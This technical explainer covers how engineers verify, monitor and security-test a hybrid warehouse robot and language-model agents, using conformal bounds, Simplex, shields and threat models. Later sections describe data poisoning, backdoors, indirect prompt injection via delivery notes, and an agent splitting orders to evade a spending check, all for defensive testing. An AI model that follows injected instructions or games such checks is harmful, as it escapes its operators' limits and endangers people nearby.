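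They also have to compare the network's errors on real and simulated images. They can photograph a dummy at known positions, recreate the same scenes in the simulator and run the network on both sets. Similar average errors aren't enough, because the largest overestimates cause the collisions. If overestimates reach 0.25 metres on the real images but never exceed 0.15 metres on the simulated ones, passing simulated runs should not count towards approval.

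Finally, engineers should repeat some of the simulated passes and failures in the warehouse. The simulation results count only for the conditions in which the warehouse results matched them.

### Closed-loop reachability

Simulation follows one run at a time. Closed-loop reachability analysis instead calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach from given starting conditions, then checks whether the set includes a collision. To avoid modelling every possible image, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, replace the sensor and the network with the true value plus an error:

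estimate = true value + error

action = controller(estimate)

next state = dynamics(state, action)

Suppose the robot's distance estimate is off by at most 0.2 metres. While a stationary person is at least 1.8 metres away, no estimate triggers the braking rule. Between 1.4 and 1.8 metres, the estimate may fall on either side of the threshold, so the analysis follows one branch in which the robot brakes and another in which it drives on. Below 1.4 metres, the robot always brakes. Across all branches, it stops between 0.05 and 0.6 metres from the person. With errors of up to 0.3 metres, one branch ends in a collision.

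Real systems have more complicated dynamics, so verification tools enclose the reachable states in simpler shapes that also contain some unreachable ones. This extra space grows with each step, which can prevent a tool from proving that a safe system is safe.

### Behaviour trees that contain neural networks

Behaviour trees are a good example of closed-loop verification because their rules are explicit. A robot runs the tree from the top at regular intervals. Some nodes check conditions, others choose actions, and the nodes above them determine what runs next. In *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) added nodes that call a neural network. In one example, the network steers a drone around obstacles on a grid. They ran the network on all 6,250,000 combinations of drone and target position, stored the answers in a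 table and gave the table and the tree to a model checker. The model checker proved in less than 30 seconds that the drone never enters an obstacle. They also tried to verify that the drone always reaches a reachable target, but stopped that check after an hour.

They also modelled a simplified aircraft collision avoidance system with five networks. The model checker proved that the aircraft stay at least 200 feet apart, but it checked their distance only every six seconds, and the model rounded their positions heavily and let them turn instantly. The aircraft could collide between two checks, and the paper warns that the model can't be used to argue that the real system is correct.

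A later drone experiment found a failure that would be hard to see by examining the network alone. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to steer a drone on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. One chose the correct action for all of its training examples, and the other for 99.95% of them. The model checker proved that neither drone ever hits an obstacle, but it could prove that the drone always reaches a reachable target only for the first network. With the second, an error in 1 of 2,000 examples could leave the drone permanently stuck, because the network chose an action that made no progress and then received the same input again.

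*BehaVerify* also reports a fault in the rules of another drone. Because some nodes stored what they had been doing, a response to a low battery could prevent the drone from detecting that the battery had become critical, and the drone then failed to land. The drone's behavior tree came from an earlier verification study whose specification didn't require a battery check.

These proofs are exact for the models because the researchers could list every input, which is impossible with camera images. The robot's engineers can still use a model checker on its rules if they replace the network with the contract and let the estimate take any value within 0.2 metres of the true distance. They then need evidence that the network's estimates stay within that limit.

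### Conformal bounds on perception error

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a limit for the next encounter. Suppose the engineers record 999 encounters and note the network's largest overestimate in each. They sort these values and take the 950th smallest. The largest overestimate in the next encounter then has at least a 95% probability of being no higher. In general, for N encounters and a permitted probability of error α, they take the value with rank

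k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The method works because the new encounter is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It doesn't require errors to follow a particular distribution, and engineers don't have to analyse the inside of the network.

It does require the encounters to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. A new warehouse, a dirty lens or a new uniform can break this assumption. So can a change to the rules, because the robot then visits different positions and captures different images. The engineers use one value per encounter because images within an encounter depend on each other. The 95% is also an average, so the limit could fail much more often in low sun.

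The warehouse needs a limit that holds far more than 95% of the time. Exceeding the limit doesn't always cause a collision, but 5% is 500 times the permitted rate of missed stops. To keep failures within the network's share of 8 in 100,000, conformal prediction needs at least 12,499 encounters, and with that many the limit is the largest overestimate among them. That guarantee is an average over the samples the engineers might have drawn. For 95% confidence in the limit from their own sample, they need about 37,400 encounters, similar to the number in the earlier pass/fail test.

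### Different bounds for different states

One limit for all situations can be too cautious. If the network makes large errors only near the loading door, a limit that covers them makes the robot appear unsafe everywhere. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into regions and calculates a separate limit for each. The method splits a total error probability of 5% among the regions, so each of seven regions gets about 0.7%. An optimisation program chooses the region boundaries that should lead to the smallest reachable sets.

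They tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed for the other. One network estimated the car's position from blurred images, and another controlled the car, using its true speed. With 4,000 simulated runs, half of them reserved for testing, the results at 95% confidence were:

| Method | Largest reachable set |
|---|---|
| One limit for all positions | 0.939 |
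| Seven equal regions | 0.203 |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 |
| Limits that vary with time | 0.225 |

The optimised regions halved the largest set compared with the time-based method, but took about five times as long to calculate. The advantage also depended on how well the researchers tuned the competing method. When Geng and colleagues used 200 runs instead of 100 to tune it, its largest set shrank to 0.177.

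Geng and colleagues also tested a one-tenth-scale racing car that used a laser scanner to steer around a corner. Using the state-based limits, they proved at 95% confidence that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls over 50 time steps. The best result with time-based limits was 20 centimetres. In the test runs, the state-based limits held 97.5% of the time, so they were somewhat cautious.

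The calculation for the car took 213 hours. The controller always steered fully left or fully right, so the number of branches grew quickly, and the researchers had to merge similar ones. Allowing at most 25 branches per step instead of 300 cut the time to 49 hours, but the proved distance fell to 9 centimetres.

The racing result is promising because the system has a real sensor type and more than one changing state. But the model assumes that the wheels don't slip, and Waite and colleagues leave transferring guarantees from simulation to a deployed system for future work. A warehouse robot would need measurements on its real floor and a much lower error probability.

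### Compositional verification

Compositional verification derives a property of the whole system from separate results about its components. For the robot, engineers would use statistics to show that the network meets its contract, and prove that the rules prevent a collision whenever the network meets it. They would also need to check that each component's guarantees cover the other's assumptions. If the network violates its contract in at most 8 of 100,000 encounters and the proof is correct, network errors cause at most that many collisions.

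The network's error rate changes with the conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a separate probabilistic model of perception for each environmental condition. A proof rule then bounds the system's probability of error however the conditions vary. The case studies cover a simulated racing car and an experimental system that guides aircraft on taxiways. The robot's engineers could use the same idea to cover moves between bright and dark aisles, if their data represent each condition well.

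Another option is to verify the network and the reasoning together. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025) studies systems in which a network supplies symbols and a second component calculates the probability of an answer. A co-author's summary, *Best Paper at NeSy 2025* (2025), reports that a basic version of the problem is NP^PP-complete. Roughly, the verifier has to search through possible disturbances and, for each one, add up probabilities over many combinations of symbols. The researchers therefore calculate approximate bounds, which scale exponentially better than exact methods, and demonstrate them on autonomous driving data. Contracts avoid this joint calculation, but they can be too cautious because they discard information about which errors occur together.

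### Using foundation models to write specifications and tests

Writing contracts, scenarios and oracles takes a lot of work. In their October 2026 agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose using foundation models for part of it. These are large models, such as language models, that developers train on broad data and use for many tasks. A foundation model would generate a specification or test, other programs would check it, and the model would use any errors to try again.

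Existing tools do parts of this. TARGET uses a language model to translate traffic rules into a restricted language, checks the result and turns it into driving scenarios. According to the agenda, the restricted language makes the scenarios more accurate and lets engineers trace each test back to a traffic rule. SAFE extracts the participants, movements and conditions from accident reports, including their road sketches, and simulates similar crashes.

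The larger design is still a proposal. It would connect specifications, tests, proofs and checks during operation, using one shared description of the world. Zheng and colleagues don't report a complete system built this way, or measure whether it finds more failures or costs less than current methods. They also list several open problems, including how to combine different kinds of evidence and how to tell whether the shared description matches reality.

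The case for using a language model to generate tests is stronger than for using one to generate specifications. A model might read the warehouse's accident log and suggest a scenario in which someone kneels to pick up a dropped box. If the suggestion is useless, the engineers waste a simulation run. But if the model writes a contract that measures the distance to the torso instead of the nearest part of the body, every later test could pass while the robot hits people's feet. A solver can check the contract for contradictions, but a person has to notice that it specifies the wrong distance.

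## Rules that monitor and limit a learned component in operation

Tests before release cannot find every failure of the warehouse robot's network, so the robot's maker may add a runtime monitor, a component that checks another component during operation and can trigger a safe response. For example, the robot could have a separate laser scanner and a fixed rule that applies the brakes when the scanner measures an object closer than a set distance, whatever the network estimates.

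The rule has to leave the robot enough room to stop. If the scanner takes up to 0.2 seconds from measurement to braking, the robot travels up to 0.3 metres in that time and another 0.75 metres while braking. Allowing 0.05 metres each for measurement error and clearance gives a threshold of 1.15 metres. The network's stopping rule triggers at 1.6 metres, so the scanner normally applies the brakes only if the network has failed to detect someone.

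### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test complex new controllers safely. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The high-performance controller proposes an action.
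2. The monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the simpler controller could recover from that state without breaking the safety limit.
4. If it could, the system carries out the action. If not, the simpler controller takes over until the system is well within its limits again.

The monitor must switch to the simpler controller while recovery is still possible, allowing for every delay. The warehouse robot's simpler controller only brakes, and at full speed it must take over at least 1.05 metres from a person to stop in time.

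Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested the design on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They first calculated the states from which two simple path-following controllers could recover. Then they injected steering faults and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The table shows the largest deviation from the path, in metres:

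| Look-ahead | Simulation with the model used in the proof | More realistic simulation, circular path | Physical robot, circular paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 seconds | not tested | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 seconds | not tested | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 seconds | not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The shortest look-ahead was enough in 4,000 simulated runs with the model used in the proof. But that model left out wheel slip and motor delays, and the physical robot needed a look-ahead 15 times as long. Jäger and colleagues found this value by trial and error and want to include the missing effects in the proof.

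In another test, a neural network steered the robot around an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the simpler controllers intervened about once per run. This is encouraging, but three runs are too few to learn much about rare failures.

### Blocking individual actions

A shield lets the learned controller choose actions but blocks any that would violate a formal rule. Engineers build a model of the system's states and actions, then calculate the states from which the system can always avoid harm. During operation, the shield allows an action only if every possible next state belongs to this set. For example, if the warehouse robot is 1.1 metres from a person, driving on for another 0.1 seconds would reduce the distance to 0.95 metres. The robot needs 1.05 metres to stop, so the shield permits only braking.

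The guarantee holds if the model is correct, the shield has accurate information about the current state, at least one safe action is always available and the system can avoid harm completely. When some risk is unavoidable, such a shield may block almost every action, so researchers have developed shields that accept a small probability of harm. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual versions do not keep the total risk below the limit, because they evaluate each action separately and small risks can add up.

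They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some controllers that already meet it. Suppose a system is equally likely to enter either of two situations. Each offers a harmless action and a harmful one, and the permitted probability of harm is 50%. A controller meets the limit if it chooses the harmful action in only one situation, but not if it does so in both. The shield observes only the situation that occurs, so to guarantee the limit it has to block the harmful action in at least one of the two. This also interferes with a controller that chooses the harmful action only in that situation and therefore already met the limit.

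In a simulated drone delivery task, an unshielded controller that ignored safety had a 91% probability of failure. A classical shield cut this to zero but allowed only 16% of the controller's choices. When the permitted failure probability was 20%, one of the new shields allowed 74% of the choices and just met the limit. In a simulated power-management task, a common heuristic shield blocked nothing and left the failure probability at 48%, whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%.

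Engineers often lack an exact model and have to learn one from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield whose guarantee, when the model is learned, holds only with a stated confidence. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields based on learned models led to about as many safety violations as an ideal "oracle" shield in most test environments. An agent that performs its task well may still need a shield. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into simulated lava throughout training.

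### Shields that depend on learned perception

A shield cannot choose safe actions reliably if a neural network gives it the wrong state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses conformal prediction to obtain a set of plausible states and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. For example, if a robot's network puts a person between 1 and 2 metres away, the shield allows only actions that are safe at 1 metre. As with the conformal limits on distance errors, the guarantee can fail if the shield's interventions change which images the system sees. The system can also get stuck in a state where the shield allows no action.

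Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, measured both problems in a simulation of an aircraft that uses camera images to follow a runway's centre line. The shields had an exact model of the aircraft's movement but had to estimate the network's error rates from data. Each shield completed 200 runs of 20 steps, at the setting that gave it the fewest failures:

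| How the shield judges the aircraft's position | Failed | Got stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the current image only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| From all images so far, with one estimate of the error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| From all images so far, assuming the worst plausible error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The shield with the lowest failure rate was useless because every flight either failed or was stopped by the shield. The most careful method still failed in a quarter of runs, and its formal guarantee weakens over time. If each step is safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At the 95% setting, 66% of runs avoided failure.

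### Detecting inputs outside the operating domain

A third kind of monitor checks whether the system is still in its operating domain. For conditions that no simple sensor can measure, engineers collect examples inside the domain and examples just outside it in every way they can think of, then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They also set the classifier's alarm threshold and decide what the system should do after an alarm.

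The alarm has to come early enough for the system to reach a safe state. If the robot's light sensor averages its readings over 2 seconds, the robot can drive 3 metres into an aisle that is too dark before the alarm sounds. The robot could instead slow down at the entrance until it has a reliable reading.

A novelty detector is meant to flag unfamiliar objects, which can appear even inside the operating domain. It typically compares the network's internal representation of an input with those of known objects. But the National Academies explain that networks learn only the features they need for their training task. A network trained only on adults might represent a nearby child as an adult further away, and the detector would then not flag the child as unfamiliar.

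Engineers can test a novelty detector with unfamiliar objects that they kept out of training. The measured error rate is meaningful only if those objects represent the unfamiliar ones the system will meet in operation, which nobody can check before deployment. Domain detectors have a similar problem, so the Academies recommend independent teams for their test data too.

### Testing the monitor and its fallback

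A monitor doesn't intervene in most ordinary trials, so to test it, engineers have to make the learned component fail. They can replace the robot's distance estimate with 20 metres, the value for an empty aisle, and drive the robot towards a dummy. If the scanner stops the robot in all 299 independent encounters, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1 person in 100 in the conditions tested. They also need security tests, because an attacker may try to blind or trigger the scanner.

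In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on a simulated car with a rule-based laser check. They recorded a learned controller's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the check and in none with it. The car did not finish its route in the runs with the check either, because each run ended when it stopped.

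False alarms matter because people may switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting their work. When Bansal and colleagues put the obstacle beside the car's lane, the car finished only one run in ten with the laser check. It finished seven in ten when the check used the learned lane detector. The warehouse robot's scanner takes 20 measurements a second, or 72,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would cause about seven unnecessary stops an hour. Engineers could require two alarms in a row, but in the extra 0.05 seconds the robot would move 7.5 centimetres closer to a person, which is more than its clearance.

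Delay tests have to look for the longest delay rather than the average. In 81,749 decisions on the delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues' monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Both are well within the 50-millisecond control cycle, but delays longer than those observed may be possible.

The fallback needs its own tests, starting from the worst states in which the monitor might trigger it. If worn brakes decelerate the warehouse robot at only 0.9 metres per second squared, it will hit a person at about 0.85 metres per second even though the scanner triggered at 1.15 metres. Switching between fallbacks can also fail. With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, each of the delivery robot's two simple controllers kept it within the 1-metre limit when used alone. The robot exceeded the limit when the monitor could use both controllers and switched directly to the faster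 one.

### When the network and the scanner miss the same person

Suppose the robot's network misses 1 person in 1,000, far more than the 8 in 100,000 that the engineers allowed it. The scanner misses 1 in 100, and the maker hopes that the two together will be good enough. The probability that both miss someone is

P(both miss) = P(network misses) · P(scanner misses, given that the network misses)

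If the network and the scanner fail independently, the chance that both miss a person is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. If the scanner misses 30% of the people the network misses, the chance is 0.001 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. That is three times the limit for the whole robot, although neither component's own miss rate has changed. The correlation between their failures is only about 0.09, which could easily look negligible in a test report.

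A shared difficulty is enough to cause this. Suppose a pallet half hides the person in 1% of encounters, and in these the network misses 9% of people and the scanner misses 33%. Even if the two fail independently in these encounters, both miss the person in about 3 of every 10,000 encounters overall (0.01 × 0.09 × 0.33).

Shared software can have the same effect. Bansal and colleagues prove that their safety guarantee fails if the monitor and the obstacle detector it checks both use the output of the same learned component, such as a shared preprocessing step. They let the monitor use lane detection because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's output. But both use the same sensor data, so a dirty sensor could mislead both. The paper excludes this by assuming that the sensors work and the detected lanes are correct. Its experiments also cannot show how often the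 learned detector and the laser check would miss the same obstacle, because the researchers chose when the learned layer failed.

Assuming that the network and the scanner miss independently saves a lot of testing, but testing them separately does not measure how often both miss in the same encounter. At 95% confidence each, engineers need 2,995 encounters without a miss to support the network's miss rate and 299 to support the scanner's. Showing directly that both miss in no more than 1 in 100,000 encounters would take about 300,000 encounters without a joint miss.

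To keep joint misses within the original 8 in 100,000, the scanner may miss at most 8% of the people the network misses. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers need 36 cases in which the network misses a person, and the scanner must detect the person in every case. The network misses 1 person per 1,000 encounters, so collecting these cases takes about 36,000 encounters, almost as many as testing the pair directly. Engineers can save time by staging situations in which the network is known to fail, but they then have to show that the staged failures resemble those in normal use.

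### Rule checks on language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for example to send a payment, delete a file or start a simulation. A rule check between the agent and the tool compares each proposed call with a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. The agent must have no other way to reach the tool.

The check also needs reliable information. Suppose an agent may order spare parts for up to 500 euros. If it splits a 1,200-euro order into three orders of 400 euros, the check can detect the split only if it keeps a record of earlier orders. If larger orders require a manager's approval, the check should read that approval from the purchasing system, not from a field that the agent fills in. Even then, the rules may not express the policy's intended meaning, as the errors in automatically translated policies show.

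*GURU*, the design for automating engineering and operations, uses language models only to translate people's requests into structured records and to help people review evidence. Other learned models propose actions. Before an important action reaches a tool, a rules engine checks units, permitted ranges, preconditions and safety limits. A violation can block the action, trigger a fallback or send the decision to a person. A validated physics program or algorithm then makes the final decision. The developers, at the company MSBAI, argue that a second language model is a weaker check because it often shares the first one's blind spots. The robot's two sensors have the same dependence problem.

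These are design claims, but the developers also tested the system without the rules. When it generated simulation grids for 312 aircraft surfaces, removing the rules reduced the grids' coverage of the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the surface, from 98% to 85%. This is good evidence that the rules improved the grids, though the test used an earlier grid generator. The test did not measure how many dangerous or harmless actions the rules would block. For nuclear reactors, a rule that rejects commands predicted to overheat the fuel is still part of a design, and several of the mechanisms it would work with are still research goals.

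Range checks also cannot detect a plausible mistranslation. If an engineer asks for a simulation at Mach 0.6 and the language model writes 0.8, both values may be within the limits. The physics program would then accurately simulate a flight the engineer did not ask for.

### Does a verified monitor make it unnecessary to assure the network?

Bansal and colleagues aim to tolerate the learned layer's faults during operation instead of eliminating them beforehand. If a verified monitor and its fallback prevented every collision, the network's mistakes could only cause delays. This approach can work for a particular hazard. If the warehouse robot's scanner and brakes met the 1-in-10,000 limit by themselves, the maker could leave the network's miss rate out of its argument about collisions.

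But the scanner misses 1 person in 100. To keep joint misses within 8 in 100,000, the network has to find at least 99.2% of the people the scanner misses. This is much easier than missing at most 8 in 100,000 people without the scanner, but the maker still needs evidence of how well the network finds people, especially in situations that are hard for the scanner.

The argument fails if the monitor relies on the same perception as the component it checks. The robot's original stopping rule is simple and verified, but it does nothing when the network classifies an occupied aisle as empty. Scarbro and Mangal's shields had the same weakness.

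Monitoring also fails if the system has no safe fallback. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a drone that switches off its motors falls. Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending autonomous operation when a shield permits no action, which helps only if the system can abort safely or a person can take over in time. Even a warehouse robot, moving at 1.5 metres per second, cannot stop in time if someone steps out from behind a shelf 0.8 metres ahead, however good its monitor is. It would have to approach such corners at about 1.1 metres per second to stop in time.

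## Testing security across the whole system

An attacker can try to defeat the warehouse robot's network and its laser scanner at the same time. If the two fail independently, both miss the same person only once in 100,000 encounters, but that figure means little if an attacker chooses when each one fails. Security testers therefore begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack the system, which parts they could reach and what harm could follow.

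ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024), a report from one of the EU's three recognised standards organisations, names confidentiality, integrity and availability as security properties. For the robot, these mean that outsiders cannot read secret data, nobody can alter the rules without permission, and the robot works when staff need it. According to the report, a security fault can become a safety fault if it affects a safety measure. For example, an intruder who switches off the scanner removes the protection on which the maker's collision figures depend.

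### Why average failure rates do not measure security

A safety test estimates how often the robot fails in ordinary use. Suppose a printed pattern always hides a person from the network, and 1 in a million of the people the robot meets wears it. The pattern adds 1 in a million to the rate of missed stops, a hundredth of the rate the maker allows, and a random sample of 29,956 encounters has only a 3% chance of including it. But someone who knows about the pattern could print it on the warehouse's next batch of safety vests, and the network would miss almost everyone.

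If h(x) is the probability of a collision in situation x, the two risks are

ordinary use: Σ O(x) · h(x)

attack: the largest h(x) for any x in A

O(x) is again the probability that x occurs in use, and A is the set of situations that the attacker can bring about. Someone with a sticker can bring about far fewer situations than a technician with access to the update server. A pass criterion for security therefore has to specify the attacker's access, knowledge and time. For example, the maker might require that two outside testers, given the manuals and a connection to the warehouse network, fail to disable the robot's stopping functions in 20 working days. A pass is evidence about attackers with similar skills and resources, but a better-funded group might still succeed.

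Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Locking the account after ten attempts cuts this to just under 10%. The system "blocks 99% of attacks" in both cases, so that figure alone doesn't show how likely an attacker is to eventually succeed.

### A threat model for the robot

Suppose the robot receives updates over the warehouse network, and a language model reads delivery notes and sends it jobs. Its threat model might look like this:

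| Part | Property to protect | Test | Evidence for a certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Integrity, known origin | Put marked false labels into a copy and see whether the checks find them | Source, date and labeller of each recording |
| Network | Integrity, secrecy of the weights | Alter a copy of the file and see whether the robot refuses to load it | Fingerprint of the approved file, training history |
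| Rules and knowledge base | Integrity | Try to change a threshold and a map entry from every type of account | Version history with approvals, results of the rule checks |
| Sensors | Integrity and availability of measurements | Simulate false, missing and contradictory readings in a closed area | Recordings of when the robot stopped |
| Interfaces | Integrity and timeliness of messages | Send altered, repeated and late messages on a test bench | Results for each line of the interface contract |
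| Update channel | Authenticity | Offer unsigned, altered and outdated updates | List of people who can sign updates, log of refusals |
| Operator | Proper authority | Send staff a fictitious request to raise the speed limit | Access list, results of the exercise |

Some of this evidence has to come from the computers that train and run the model. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes a specification that covers secure boot, which helps ensure that nobody has altered system components, and logs that resist alteration or deletion. It also covers a model bill of materials, a verifiable record of how developers built and trained a model. A certifier could use these records to check that the network in the robot is the one engineers tested, but not to detect that a supplier had delivered false data.

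### Poisoned data and manipulated inputs

In data poisoning, an attacker introduces malicious data into a training set. For example, a supplier's images might have distance labels that are too large for people in orange vests, so the network learns to overestimate how far away those people are. Tests with orange vests would probably reveal this. A backdoor is harder to find because the network misbehaves only when a particular feature appears, so tests without that feature won't reveal it.

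Engineers can remeasure some of the labelled distances. If 2,000 of 100,000 labels are false, checking 149 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 20 are false, they would need to check about 14,000 for the same chance. They can also train the network with and without each supplier's data, then compare the errors for different clothes and lighting conditions. Neither check rules out a small, well-hidden change, so the origin of the data matters as well.

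An evasion attack manipulates the input and leaves the model unchanged. The worst-case searches from robustness testing can suggest candidate attacks, but they usually assume that the attacker can set every pixel. An attacker who can't access the camera's data has to change something in the aisle, and the change has to keep working as the robot approaches and the angle and light vary. Testers should try digital changes if the threat model includes access to the camera's data, and physical objects if it doesn't. In both cases, they should record the network's output and whether the robot stopped.

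### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this confusion to make the model produce unintended or harmful output. The injection is indirect if the attacker's text is in something the model reads, such as a delivery note, instead of coming from the user.

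To test for this, engineers can add instructions to the test notes for the model to take harmless but forbidden actions, such as changing a dummy speed setting. They should vary the wording, language and position of the instructions, and count the forbidden commands that reach the robot. The model's written reply is a poor measure because the model could write a refusal and still send the command, or write that it will comply and have a rule check block the command.

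Such a rule check might let the model create jobs between listed shelves and packing tables, but give it no access to speeds or thresholds. This limits the damage even if the injection works. The model could still misuse a permitted action, for example by sending twenty valid jobs to the same table until robots block the aisle. The tests have to include such cases because a list of forbidden commands would miss them.

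### Rules as protection and as targets

An unauthorised rule change takes effect at once and does what the intruder wants. If someone lowers the scanner's threshold from 1.15 metres to 0.5 and the network then misses a person, the robot hits that person at about 1.3 metres per second. The change is easier to detect than poisoning, because engineers can compare the rules in the robot with the approved version. They usually compare cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the file that almost certainly change if anyone alters it. They have to store the approved hash where the intruder can't replace it.

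Comparing a file's hash with that of the approved version can reveal changes that the checks for conflicts and gaps would miss, such as an intruder marking an emergency exit as a parking space on the robot's map. A matching hash shows only that the file is the approved one, so it would not reveal a harmful rule that a dishonest employee had got approved. Having a second reviewer makes it harder to get such a rule approved.

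A protective rule can block one attack and create another. A printed pattern that hides people from the camera network may not affect a laser's distance measurement, so the scanner rule can still stop the robot. But anyone who can trigger the scanner can also stop the robot at will. If the robot stops in front of an emergency exit, this attack on availability becomes a safety problem. The account lock has a similar weakness, because an outsider can lock out the supervisor by making ten false attempts. When engineers add a protective rule, they should find out who controls the inputs that trigger it and who can change the rule itself, then add both routes to the threat model.

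### Protecting components or testing the whole system

Testers have good reasons to concentrate on components. They can try thousands of manipulated images on the network in the time it takes to stage one encounter. When they find a weakness, they know which part to repair, and a supplier can test and repair a component before any customer has built a robot. Some component protections also prevent whole groups of attacks. If the robot loads only rule files with a valid digital signature, an intruder without the signing key can't install a false rule file.

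An attack can succeed even when every component meets its own specification. Suppose an intruder resends a genuine message from ten seconds ago that reported an empty aisle. The message was correct when the network sent it, the signature is valid, and the rule responds correctly to the distance it receives. The interface contract requires the rule to stop the robot if the time stamp is too old, but only a test of the connected parts shows whether the program does this. ETSI accepts that security testing "does not end at the component level", though its report leaves integration testing out of scope.

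Whole-system tests can also show that a weakness is less urgent than it seemed. Suppose testers find 40 manipulated scenes in which the network overestimates the distance by more than 0.2 metres. When they stage all 40, the scanner stops the robot in 37, so the other three need attention first. The testers then have to repeat the 37 while interfering with the scanner, since a real attacker could do the same.

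In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expect "hybrid" systems, which connect foundation models to conventional symbolic software, to become more common and to bring new security problems. They recommend designing security in from the start and developing defences that engineers can prove correct. They base these recommendations on a review of the field and do not establish how much such defences would cost.

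Few experiments have tested complete systems. *AD$^2$* (2026) notes that most earlier research on attacks against autonomous driving examined single tasks or modules. The paper instead tests attacks on complete driving systems in a closed loop, where each action changes what the vehicle sees next. It assumes that the attacker doesn't know the system's internal workings, and it uses three kinds of interference: camera blur caused by sound waves, electromagnetic distortion of the images, and small digital changes that add ghost objects. The findings led to a fast attack detector for the complete driving system.

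This is a better guide to testing the robot than an experiment on separate images, but it covers only part of the threat model. All three attacks target perception, and none changes a rule, a map or an update. The driving systems also optimise perception and planning together before a controller carries out the plan, so they lack the robot's clear boundary between a network and hand-written rules.

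The robot's engineers could run the same encounters under four conditions: no attack, an attack on the network, an unauthorised rule change, and both together. They would need at least two measures. According to *Safety2Drive* (2025), system-level evaluations of autonomous driving typically consider the collision rate and how much of the route the vehicle completes. Measuring route completion would reveal an attack that only keeps the robot from moving.

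### What ETSI EN 304 223 requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard with the number EN 304 223. ETSI (2026) announced its publication on 14 January. It developed from DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK's technology ministry wrote. The standard applies to AI systems that organisations intend to deploy, including those with deep neural networks, and leaves out systems that academics build only for research. Its 13 principles follow a system through five phases:

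| Phase | Principles | A requirement that affects the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function and performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Assess the security risks of each new setting |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | Test the system's security before release |
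| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected parties | Explain limitations and possible failures |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Supply updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | Log the actions of the system and its users |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Delete data and configuration details securely |

The standard requires ("shall") developers to test every system they release as part of a security assessment. It only recommends ("should") that they use independent testers, and that they treat a major update like a new model and test it again. It sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed and no minimum effort for the testers, so two companies could do very different amounts of work and both report that they had tested their robots.

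No provision mentions a rule base or knowledge base, but several cover them indirectly. The definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a hybrid, and organisations have to list all their assets and the connections between them, control versions and analyse the risks of changed settings. These requirements cover the robot's thresholds and map. The more specific protections are worded more narrowly. Developers have to publish hashes for "model components" that they supply to others, and the recommended audit log covers changes to prompts and other "model configuration". A maker could read both as applying only to the network. An assessor of a hybrid system should therefore insist that the rule files, the map and the reasoning engine appear in the list of assets and receive the same protection as the network.

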